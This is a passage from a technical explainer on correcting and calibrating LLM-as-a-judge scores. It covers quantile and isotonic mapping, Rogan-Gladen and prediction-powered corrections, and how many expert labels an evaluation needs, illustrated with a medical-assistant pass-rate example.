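All three mappings also assume that new answers resemble the labeled ones. If the assistant improves, more of the judge's 4s may deserve a 4, and the mapped score of 3.1 will be too low.

*Quantiles, Not Points* compares 17 ways of adjusting scores, using four judges and five sets of human ratings on five-point scales. The researchers reserved 30% of each set for testing. Quantile matching ranked first overall. It reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches with the human score from about 42% to 55%. It had its largest advantage in reproducing the distribution of human scores. In average error, it practically tied with a method based on graded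 examples (0.52).

Adjustment also removed much of the difference between large and small judges. The average error of OpenAI's small GPT-OSS-20b came within about 0.02 points of GPT-5's. But the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494, even though some of the 17 methods could have changed the order of the scores.

None of the methods worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. A judge may be too generous on one criterion and too strict on another, and a single mapping can only average the two errors. HealthBench would probably cause the same difficulty, because it has thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

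### Changing the judge and mapping its scores

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of adjustment. A model first turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about evidence, and both stay the same for every text. The judge marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites passages from the text, and a program checks whether the citations follow the rules. A regression then combines the results into one score, and quantile matching puts that score on the human scale. The researchers fit both the regression and the quantile matching to 200 human-scored texts.

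On student essays, GPT-4o mini's quadratic-weighted kappa rose from 0.46, when the model gave only an overall score, to 0.71. To measure how much the fitting alone contributed, Hong and colleagues applied the same regression and quantile matching to the overall scores. This raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.54, about a third of the total gain.

The two regressions had different inputs. In the full method, the regression received separate scores for several traits and could learn how much weight human graders give to each. In the comparison, it received only one overall score. Some of the other two-thirds of the gain may therefore come from learning those weights rather than from the checklist and the evidence. None of the published tests removes the regression from the full method to check this.

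The extra flexibility also requires more labels. On summaries, the full method scored 0.34 with 100 labeled texts and 0.40 with 200, while the mapped overall scores got 0.37 in both cases.

### Matching the average without predicting the ratings

Lyu and Thompson tested how much a mapping can recover. They compared ratings from 33 combinations of model and prompt with the workers' ratings of 4,501 answers. The workers found 61.1% of the answers usable without edits. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave almost every answer an 8.

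Opus scored answers 3.23 points too low on average, and a trained version of Qwen scored them 1.21 points too high. These errors were hard to detect from the judges' rankings. When workers had rated two answers to the same task differently, each model picked the one they had rated higher about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

Isotonic regression reduced the average error to 0.003 points or less for all 32 combinations that had scored nearly every answer. But giving every answer the workers' average rating, without using any judge scores, did the same. An average error near zero therefore shows only that the mapped scores have about the same average as the workers' ratings.

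The scores are informative if answers with higher scores also get higher human ratings. $R^2$ measures this as the share of the variation in individual ratings that the mapped scores account for. In the 100-answer example, a constant score of 2.9 matches the experts' average exactly but has an $R^2$ of 0. The isotonic scores have the same average and an $R^2$ of 0.66 on the answers used to fit them.

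For the workplace judges, the best $R^2$ was 0.085. The workers' ratings had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, and the errors in predicting them from the best judge's scores had a standard deviation of 1.85 points.

That result is weak, but noise in the workers' ratings may explain part of it. Only one worker rated each answer, and no judge can predict that worker's mood or personal taste. If two workers' ratings of the same answer had a correlation of 0.3, even a judge that measured the true quality of every answer perfectly would reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.3. The actual limit is unknown because no two workers rated the same answer.

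The best judge also did only slightly better than a simple statistical model, and this comparison doesn't depend on that limit. Lyu and Thompson trained the model on the words in the answers, using the 36,649 training ratings. It picked the better of two answers 64.3% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the best judge.

Even a mapping that gets the average right can produce the wrong pass rate. Suppose the pass mark in the 100-answer example is 4. The experts pass 30 answers, but the highest isotonic score is 3.7, so none pass after mapping. This happens because averaging pulls every estimate toward the middle. With the workplace ratings, applying the cutoff after isotonic regression gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of usable answers.

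Mapping each judge score to the chance of a pass corrects this. Experts gave a 4 to 22 of the 30 answers that the judge scored 5, and to 8 of the 40 that it scored 4. Summed over the answers, those chances (73% and 20%) give the correct total of 30 passes. For the workplace judges, this approach cut the error in the overall share to 0.1 points or less. Again, a constant did just as well, so an accurate total doesn't show that a judge is useful.

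Developers should also choose a judge by how accurately it estimates the figure they intend to report. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly picked a judge on half the tasks and tested it on the other half. When they picked the judge that ranked answers best, its estimate of the share of usable answers was off by an average of 10.5 points. Picking the judge that estimated this share most accurately reduced the average error to 5.8 points, while picking the one with the smallest average error in its scores increased it to 17.3.

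### Separate ratings for tuning and reporting

An evaluator can't use the same expert ratings both to adjust a judge and to report its accuracy. Fitting a straight line or an isotonic regression always makes the average error zero on the answers used for the fit. In the 100-answer example, the mapped scores average 2.9, the same as the experts' ratings, and they would still average 2.9 if the ratings had been shuffled at random before the fit.

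Choosing the prompt that agrees best with expert ratings tends to exaggerate the judge's accuracy. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of its instructions on the same 40 answers, and each version would agree with the experts on 84% of answers in the long run. If the versions make their mistakes independently, luck alone will raise the best version's agreement to about 94% on those 40 answers. Versions of the same judge share many mistakes, so the exaggeration would be smaller in practice, but the best version's score would still tend to be too high.

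Melamed and colleagues therefore divide the expert labels into three parts, using 60% to revise the instructions, 20% to choose among the revised versions, and 20% to measure the chosen judge. With the company's 200 answers, this split would leave 40 for the final measurement, and the experts fail only about 12 of those. Wrongly passing one more of the 12 would lower the judge's measured specificity by about 8 percentage points.

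Cross-validation uses scarce labels more efficiently. Lyu and Thompson fit each mapping on four-fifths of the tasks and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every rating had been used for testing. They kept all the answers to a task together because a mapping fitted on some of them might score unfairly well on the rest. Cross-validation works for a formula that a computer can refit from scratch, but not for instructions written by someone who has already read every labeled answer.

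A test set also loses its value if developers keep going back to it. Lyu and Thompson had looked at their 4,501 test ratings repeatedly, so they call all their results on those ratings exploratory. For one finding, they wrote down what result would count as confirmation and then checked it on separate ratings.

If the company rewrites its judge after studying the 32 disagreements, the 84% agreement rate no longer applies to the new judge, and a rate measured on the same 200 answers would probably be too high. The company would have to pay experts to grade new answers. If it doesn't change the judge, it can use all 200 answers to correct the pass rate.

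## Correcting the average score for judge error

The judge passed 1,380 of the 2,000 answers that no expert graded. The company can correct this pass rate without knowing which grades are wrong. It only needs to estimate how many answers the judge wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed, using the 200 answers that both the judge and the experts graded.

### How far off the judge's pass rate is

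Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, meaning the share of answers that the experts would pass. Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The judge passes a share $q_1$ of the good answers and a share $1-q_0$ of the bad ones, so its expected pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

$$p-\theta = (1-q_0)(1-\theta) - (1-q_1)\theta$$

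The first term is the share of answers that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share that it wrongly fails. The bias is zero only when the two are equal. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this with a judge that, like the company's, has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Its errors cancel out when 75% of the answers are good. It overstates the pass rate when that share is lower and understates it when the share is higher.

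### Working backwards from the judge's rate

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

The hats mark quantities that the company estimates from data. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which explains why the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For the company's 2,000 answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is

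$$\frac{0.69 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = \frac{0.39}{0.60} = 0.65$$

As a check, if 1,300 of the answers are good, the judge passes 1,170 of them and 210 of the 700 bad ones, for a total of 1,380.

The denominator is Youden's $J$, a measure of how well the judge separates good answers from bad. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often, in which case the formula divides by zero. When $J$ is small, the division magnifies every error in the numerator. The result can even be impossible. If the judge had passed 95% of the answers, the formula would give a true pass rate of 108%. Lee and colleagues cut such values off at 0 or 1.

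The formula needs both error rates, and they must refer to the same unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions. The judge caught about 20% of failure patterns, but its flag rate counted conversation turns, and nobody had measured how often it flagged good turns. The paper therefore gives only a rough illustration of the correction. It also points out that if such a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could still be any value.

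The estimate of 0.65 is uncertain because the company has to estimate three quantities. A rate $r$ measured on $k$ answers has a variance of about $r(1-r)/k$, and the three variances combine as follows:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\hat p) + \hat\theta^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_1) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat q_0)}{\hat J^2}$$

The judge's pass rate comes from 2,000 answers, its sensitivity from 140 and its specificity from 60. The 95% margin is then 0.093, so the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.74. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adjusts for small samples, which gives nearly the same result here.

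This is a disappointing result from 2,000 judge verdicts. The experts passed 140 of the 200 answers they graded, and those grades alone give an estimate of 0.70 with a margin of only 0.064.

### Starting from the experts' average

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduces a method that starts from the experts' grades and uses the judge's grades to improve the estimate, without requiring the judge's sensitivity or specificity. On the 200 labeled answers, the judge passed 72% and the experts passed 70%, so the judge's pass rate was 2 points too high. The judge passed 69% of the other 2,000 answers. If its pass rate is also 2 points too high there, the true pass rate for those answers is 67%.

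The same sum can be written as the experts' average plus a difference between two judge averages:

$$0.70 + (0.69 - 0.72) = 0.67$$

In this form, the judge serves to check whether the labeled sample was typical. It passed fewer of the 2,000 answers than of the 200, which suggests that the 200 happened to be slightly better than usual, so the experts' average should come down a little. How far it should come down depends on how well the judge can tell good answers from bad. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, $\lambda$:

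$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the experts' pass rate on the labeled answers, and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{new}}$ are the judge's pass rates on the labeled and unlabeled answers. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. If both sets of answers are random samples from the same source, the difference between the judge's two pass rates is zero on average, so any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, however bad the judge is.

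The weight does affect precision. With $m$ labeled and $n$ unlabeled answers, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{m} + \lambda^2\,\text{Var}(\hat Y)\left(\frac1m+\frac1n\right) - \frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{m}$$

where $Y$ is the experts' verdict on an answer and $\hat Y$ is the judge's. The first term is the uncertainty in the experts' average. The second is noise that the judge's averages add. The third is noise that they remove: when the labeled sample contains unusually many good answers, the judge's average on it tends to be high as well, and subtracting that average cancels part of the error. The variance is smallest at

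$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{(1+m/n)\,\text{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

In the example, the judge and the experts agreed in passing 126 of the 200 answers, or 63%. The covariance is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.72 = 0.126, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The best weight is therefore 0.126/(1.1 × 0.2016), or about 0.57. The estimate becomes 0.70 − 0.57 × 0.03, or about 0.68, with a margin of 0.052.

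The company could also have reached 0.68 by counting each judge pass as an 87.5% chance of a good answer and each fail as a 25% chance, then averaging those chances over all 2,200 answers.

| Method | Weight on the judge's difference | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | – | 0.69 | 0.020, ignoring its mistakes |
| Experts only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.064 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.052 |
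| Prediction-powered, full weight | 1 | 0.67 | 0.059 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 0.65 | 0.093 |

The uncorrected rate has the smallest margin of error and happens to lie close to the others. Its margin accounts only for random variation in which answers the judge saw, so it would shrink toward zero with more answers even if the judge were badly biased.

### Why Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge

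*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when the error rates come from the labeled answers, the Rogan-Gladen estimate equals the prediction-powered estimate with a weight of $1/J$. The table therefore gives Rogan-Gladen a weight. Here the weight is 1/0.6, or 1.67, and the estimate is again 0.70 − 1.67 × 0.03 = 0.65.

That weight is far above the best one because Rogan-Gladen treats the whole gap between the judge's two pass rates as a real difference in quality. Each point of true difference moves this judge's pass rate by only 0.6 points, so Rogan-Gladen turns a gap of 3 points into an estimated difference of 5. But the standard error of the gap is 3.3 points, so two random samples of these sizes would often differ by 3 points by chance alone. Some of the gap may also come from which answers the judge happened to misjudge. Multiplying the gap by 1.67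 magnifies both kinds of noise.

Having the judge grade more answers would hardly help. About 87% of the variance in the Rogan-Gladen estimate comes from estimating the judge's error rates, especially its specificity, which was measured on only 60 bad answers. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the margin would be 0.086, wider than the experts' own. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and 0.85 is enough only when half the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

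*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples from a single source, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference at full weight unless the judge is perfect. In the paper's simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, the Rogan-Gladen confidence intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight.

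Rogan-Gladen is less precise because it leaves out the experts' own pass rate, not because it models the judge's error rates. Chen and colleagues also fit the true pass rate and both error rates jointly, choosing the values that make all the observed verdicts most likely. In large samples this is as precise as the tuned weight, because it uses the experts' pass rate too. In the company's example it gives the same estimate, 0.68.

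They then tested the methods on people's votes from Chatbot Arena. For three pairs of models, they treated a random 10% of the votes as labeled and tried to estimate the win rate across all the votes. Rogan-Gladen's 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tuned weight, the intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. In some cases, the uncorrected judge's intervals missed the true win rate in all 1,000 random splits.

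Chen and colleagues didn't compare these widths with those from human labels alone. The ordinary formula would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 labeled votes for each pair. On this data, the corrections fixed the judge's bias, but the judge apparently added nothing beyond the human labels. Both judges were weak, with a $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46.

### Choosing the weight from few labels

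Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote in *PPI++* that tuning the weight always improves on the labels alone, a guarantee that holds for large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that evaluators want the judge's help most when they have few labels, but a small sample also gives a poor estimate of the best weight. They show that for normally distributed scores with $m$ labels, tuning reduces the error only if the correlation between the judge and the experts exceeds $1/\sqrt{m-2}$. This threshold is 0.28 with 15 labels and 0.07 with 200. They find a similar pattern for yes/no labels. The company's judge has a correlation of 0.61 with the experts, well above both thresholds.

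Tuning with a useless judge usually does little harm. In the bell-curve case, it multiplies the expected squared error by $1 + 1/(m-1)$, an increase of about 7% with 15 labels. Overconfidence is a more serious problem. The margin tends to be too small if an evaluator calculates it from the same labels used to choose the weight, because the weight was chosen to make the variance in those labels look low. Mani and colleagues describe a remedy in which the evaluator splits the labels in half, uses each half to set the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates.

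Arawjo's software instead pulls the estimated weight toward a steadier value and widens the margin to reflect uncertainty about the weight. It does not report a correction with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using only if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4. The company's judge falls just short at 0.375, although it reduces the margin from 0.064 to 0.052. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of running the judge and of getting more expert labels.

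Another way to handle scarce labels is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the joint fit but restricts the judge's error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. This makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample, but biases it if the range is wrong. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains where labels were fewest. With the company's 200 labels, the plausible range for specificity would be about 0.63 to 0.76. The joint fit's specificity and sensitivity already fall within their plausible ranges, so the estimate would stay at 0.68.

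### Correcting graded scores

Prediction-powered inference works unchanged on a 1-to-5 scale, with average scores in place of pass rates. The evaluator can also map the judge's scores onto the experts' scale before applying the correction. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with three score levels whose steps did not match the true scale. With every version of the correction, the intervals contained the true average about as often as they should, but they were narrowest after a flexible mapping. A poor mapping therefore widens the intervals but does not bias the average, as long as the correction is applied afterward.

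The Rogan-Gladen correction becomes harder to use as the scale gets longer, because the evaluator has to estimate how often the judge mistakes each score for each of the others. A pass/fail criterion has two error rates, while a six-point scale has 30. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 conference papers graded on a six-point scale by a judge that avoided extreme scores. The judge gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when 250 deserved it, and a correction based on 200 labeled papers reduced the estimate to about 265. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades before making the correction.

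### How the experts' sample was chosen

Both corrections can fail if the answers experts grade are not a random sample. Suppose the company had asked experts to grade 100 of the judge's passes and 100 of its fails. The experts would pass about 87.5 of the first group and 25 of the second, for an average of 0.56. Prediction-powered inference at full weight would then give 0.56 + (0.69 − 0.50) = 0.75. Rogan-Gladen would give 0.86, because choosing answers by the judge's verdict distorts both error rates.

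The company can easily fix this if it knows how it chose the answers. It can weight each one by how underrepresented its group is, which brings the estimate back to 0.68. The fix is harder if the choice of what to label next depends on earlier results, for example if experts concentrate on assistants that look closely matched. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that evaluators choose items without regard to earlier results, though newer methods relax this assumption.

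### When the mix of answers changes

Lee and colleagues knowingly recommend the less precise correction because they expect evaluators to pay for one calibration set and reuse it on new batches of answers. The share of good answers may differ between batches.

Suppose the company updates its assistant, and only 50% of the new version's answers are good. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, it passes 60% of them. The company has no new expert grades, so it applies each correction with the old 200:

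| Method | Estimate (true rate 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Judge only, uncorrected | 0.60 |
| Experts only, from the old answers | 0.70 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 0.63 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | 0.58 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.50 |

Only Rogan-Gladen gives the correct pass rate for the new answers. It uses the old answers only to estimate how often the judge passes good and bad answers, whereas prediction-powered inference also uses the old pass rate as its starting point. The tuned weight does worse than full weight because it relies more on that starting point. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where half the new answers were good and the share of good answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%.

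The right estimate for the company's 2,000 answers therefore depends on where they came from. If they came from the same assistant and the same kinds of users as the answers the experts graded, 0.68 is the better estimate. If the company changed the assistant after the experts finished grading, its best estimate without new labels is 0.65 with a margin of 0.093, and even that assumes the judge's error rates are the same for the new version.

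The judge's error rates may well change with a new version of the assistant, because a better assistant may make subtler mistakes, which are harder to catch. Suppose 80% of a new version's answers are good, but the judge catches only 50% of the bad ones instead of 70%. The judge passes 82% of the answers, and Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates turns that into 87%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 82%.

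### Sharing one calibration between models

The same assumption is riskier when evaluators compare two models. In the earlier example of two equally good versions of the medical assistant, the judge favored long answers. It passed 56% of the brief version's answers and 88% of the detailed version's, although the experts passed 70% of each. Across both versions, the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.70. Correcting both pass rates with these shared figures gives 43% for the brief version and 97% for the detailed one, which widens a false gap of 32 points to 53.

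The cause is visible in the algebra. When two models share the same error rates, the corrected difference between them is

$$\hat\theta_A - \hat\theta_B = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\hat J}$$

Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can't change which model comes out ahead. It divides the gap between their judged scores by $J$, so if the judge ranks the wrong model higher, the correction makes the error larger. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 70% for both.

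Fiedler shows this happening with real models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, so each model's true accuracy is known. Fiedler removed the final answer from each response, and a judge then decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. A random third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models. A company might do the same if it had already paid to label its current model's answers and wanted to test a challenger.

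On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were as follows. The last column gives 95% intervals for the difference.

| Method | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 | +0.048 | |
| Judge only, uncorrected | 0.699 | 0.826 | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
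| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 0.575 | 0.577 | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| Prediction-powered, tuned weight | 0.807 | 0.658 | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

Gemma was about 5 points better than Qwen, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval that ruled out a tie. The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using Qwen's error rates for Gemma assumes that the judge accepts nearly every correct answer, so Gemma's lower pass rate appears to come from wrong answers.

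A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, made the same kind of mistake even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3. With its verdicts, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 21.8 points.

Fiedler also derives how much bias to expect when model A borrows error rates from model B:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1,A}-q_{1,B}) - (1-\theta_A)(q_{0,A}-q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

Borrowed error rates predict an error of about −0.46 in the average score for Gemma's biology answers when Mistral Large is the judge. This is most of the actual error, which was −0.52.

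Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's correct answers from its wrong ones ($J$ = 0.09). Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overestimated its lead. Across two judges and two labeling budgets, three of its four intervals excluded the true difference. With such a weak judge, the tuned weight for Gemma is close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the labeled questions. Gemma's lead on those questions was probably larger by chance.

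To detect the problem in advance, Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between the models, with intervals. In biology, the differences were clearly not zero. But this check can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

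An inaccurate judge can still get the difference between two models right. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when only 33% and 31% were correct. It overestimated both models by about 39 percentage points, so the difference between them was almost exactly right.

These are two small models on a multiple-choice benchmark, and the judges did not see the final answers. A stronger judge with a clear rubric would probably have error rates that vary less between models. But evaluators can't know this without buying expert labels for every model, which removes the saving from a shared calibration. With those labels, they can use prediction-powered inference on each model separately, which is usually more precise.

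Even careful studies commonly reuse error rates measured on different data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to classify 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews as similar or not, then corrected the results with Rogan-Gladen. The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, but the calibration set contained no pairs from two human reviewers. The researchers call applying the error rates to those pairs "plausible but untested".

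Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may treat answers of the same quality differently depending on their length or style. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. This would help in the company's example, but only because the company knows that length causes the bias. When the company has no labels for a new model, a shared Rogan-Gladen correction gives a reasonable provisional estimate of that model's pass rate, but it is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

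### Errors in the experts' labels

Neither correction can fix errors in the expert labels. Suppose the experts all learned an outdated guideline, and 20 of the 140 answers they passed leave out a symptom that does need urgent care. The real pass rate on the labeled answers is then 60%, but the calculations don't change, so the corrected estimate is still 0.68. More labels from the same experts would only narrow the interval around the rate at which those experts pass answers.

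The margins also leave out differences in leniency between experts. If a single expert graded all 200 answers, the typical difference among HealthBench's physicians, 6.6 points, would exceed the whole 5.2-point margin.

The company could measure some of this error by asking a senior panel to regrade a random sample, then use Rogan-Gladen again to correct the experts' pass rate. If the experts passed 98% of the answers that the panel considered good and 10% of those it considered bad, an expert pass rate of 0.68 would become (0.68 − 0.10)/0.88, or 0.66. This estimates the panel's pass rate, and its members may have learned from the same guideline as the experts and so share some of their errors.

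## How many expert ratings are enough

Suppose the company had paid for 30 expert grades instead of 200. At a 70% pass rate, about nine of the 30 answers would be failures, and only those nine would count toward the estimate of the judge's specificity. If the judge correctly fails six of them, its measured specificity is 67%, but the 95% interval runs from 35% to 88%.

This is the Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for pass rates measured on fewer than 100 items. For a rate $\hat r$ measured on $k$ answers, with $z = 1.96$, its two ends are

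$$\frac{\hat r + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{k}+\dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

Arawjo warns against bootstrapping, a popular alternative that involves resampling the labels many times to see how much the result varies. In simulations with small samples, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

If specificity is uncertain, the corrected pass rate is uncertain too. The judge passed 69% of the 2,000 answers that no expert graded. Assuming the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a true pass rate of 17% if specificity is 35%, and 73% if it is 88%.

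The interval for specificity narrows slowly as the company buys more grades. With all 200 grades, the judge catches 42 of 60 failures, which gives a specificity of 70% and an interval of 57% to 80%. With 1,000 grades and the same error rates, the interval would still be 65% to 75%.

### When the judge matches all 30 labels

Perfect agreement on 30 answers is weaker evidence than it looks. The Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 89% to 100%, and a judge that agrees with the experts 95% of the time in the long run would match all 30 labels about one time in five. The evidence on failures is weaker still, because a judge that catches all nine failures could have a specificity of only 70%, the same as the company's judge. If developers also used the 30 answers to write the judge's instructions, the perfect score is almost no evidence of how well the judge would agree with experts on new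 answers.

Perfect agreement is also a problem for prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias from its disagreements with the experts. With no disagreements, the method treats the judge as flawless. If the judge's verdicts on 2,000 further answers were given full weight, the margin would be about 2 points, as if experts had graded all 2,000. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary answers to the labeled set for each condition, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing this. The estimated bias remains zero, but the margin grows to about 9 points.

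### How many labels the judge is worth

The value of a judge's verdicts can be expressed as a number of extra expert labels. If experts grade $N_{\text{lab}}$ of the $N$ answers that the judge scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores, a well-tuned correction is as precise as this many expert labels alone:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\dfrac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

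The company has 200 expert labels among 2,200 judged answers and a squared correlation of about 0.375. Its effective sample size is 200/(1 − 0.375 × 0.909), or about 303, so the 2,000 extra verdicts are equivalent to about 103 more expert labels. An unlimited number of verdicts would raise the effective sample size only to 320.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* uses the same relationship to plan a study before grading begins. To match the precision of $n^*$ expert labels, an evaluator needs at least $n^*(1-\rho^2)$ of them, however many answers the judge scores. With a squared correlation of 0.70 and 2,000 judged answers, 65 expert labels give the same precision as 200 without the judge. With the company's weaker judge, the evaluator would need 130.

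The number of labels that is enough depends mostly on the margin the company wants. For a pass rate near 70%, the approximate requirements are:

| 95% margin | Expert labels alone | Expert labels with 2,200 judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 81 | 51 |
| 5 points | 323 | 213 |
| 3 points | 896 | 661 |

The judge saves a smaller share of the labels at tighter margins because the number of judged answers stays fixed. To estimate the difference between two versions of the assistant within a given margin, the company needs about twice as many effective labels for each version as it would to estimate one pass rate within the same margin.

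Arawjo's minimums of 15 expert labels and a squared correlation of 0.4 are rules of thumb based mainly on simulations. Arawjo advises aiming higher, for at least 30 labels per condition, so a comparison of two versions would need at least 30 for each. At a squared correlation of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by 1.57 on average and by 1.36 in the worst case. Below 0.2, Arawjo would discard the judge's scores.

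Meeting these thresholds does not guarantee a useful answer. With 30 labels and its current judge, the company's margin would still be about 13 points. Thirty labels are also too few to show whether a judge meets the correlation threshold. If the measured squared correlation were 0.375, a rough 95% interval would run from 0.10 to 0.64. That range includes both a judge that Arawjo would discard and one that more than doubles the value of the labels.

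### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many answers it scores. The theorem holds for any unbiased correction when $0.5 \le a \le b$, where $a$ is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is right and $b$ is the share of the model's answers that truly pass. It covers pass/fail verdicts and randomly sampled labels.

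Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate, to show that no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. That method multiplies the effective number of labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

It then remains to show that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half. They do this by searching for the combination of error rates that makes it largest, but an argument they give for judges that report probabilities is shorter. Replace each verdict with $R$, the chance that an answer with that verdict truly passes. For the company's judge, $R$ is 87.5% after a pass and 25% after a fail. The share of the uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known is

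$$1-\rho^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(1-R)]}{b(1-b)}$$

In the company's case, this is 0.131/0.21, or 0.625. When the judge is wrong at least as often as the model, the numerator is at least $(1-b)/2$. The remaining share is then at least $1/(2b)$, so using the judge multiplies the effective number of labels by at most $2b$, which cannot exceed 2.

The limit makes sense because a judge can make as many mistakes as there are failures to find. If an assistant fails on 5 answers in 100 and the judge is wrong about at least 5 in 100, the judge's verdicts are weak evidence of which answers fail.

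The company's judge is right on 84% of answers and the assistant on 70%, so the theorem's condition does not hold, but the gain is still less than twofold. The judge saves the least labor on the best assistants. For example, if the assistant improves until 95% of its answers pass and the judge keeps its error rates, the judge will be right on only 89% of answers. The squared correlation will fall to 0.15, and 200 expert labels with 2,000 extra verdicts will be worth only about 232 expert labels.

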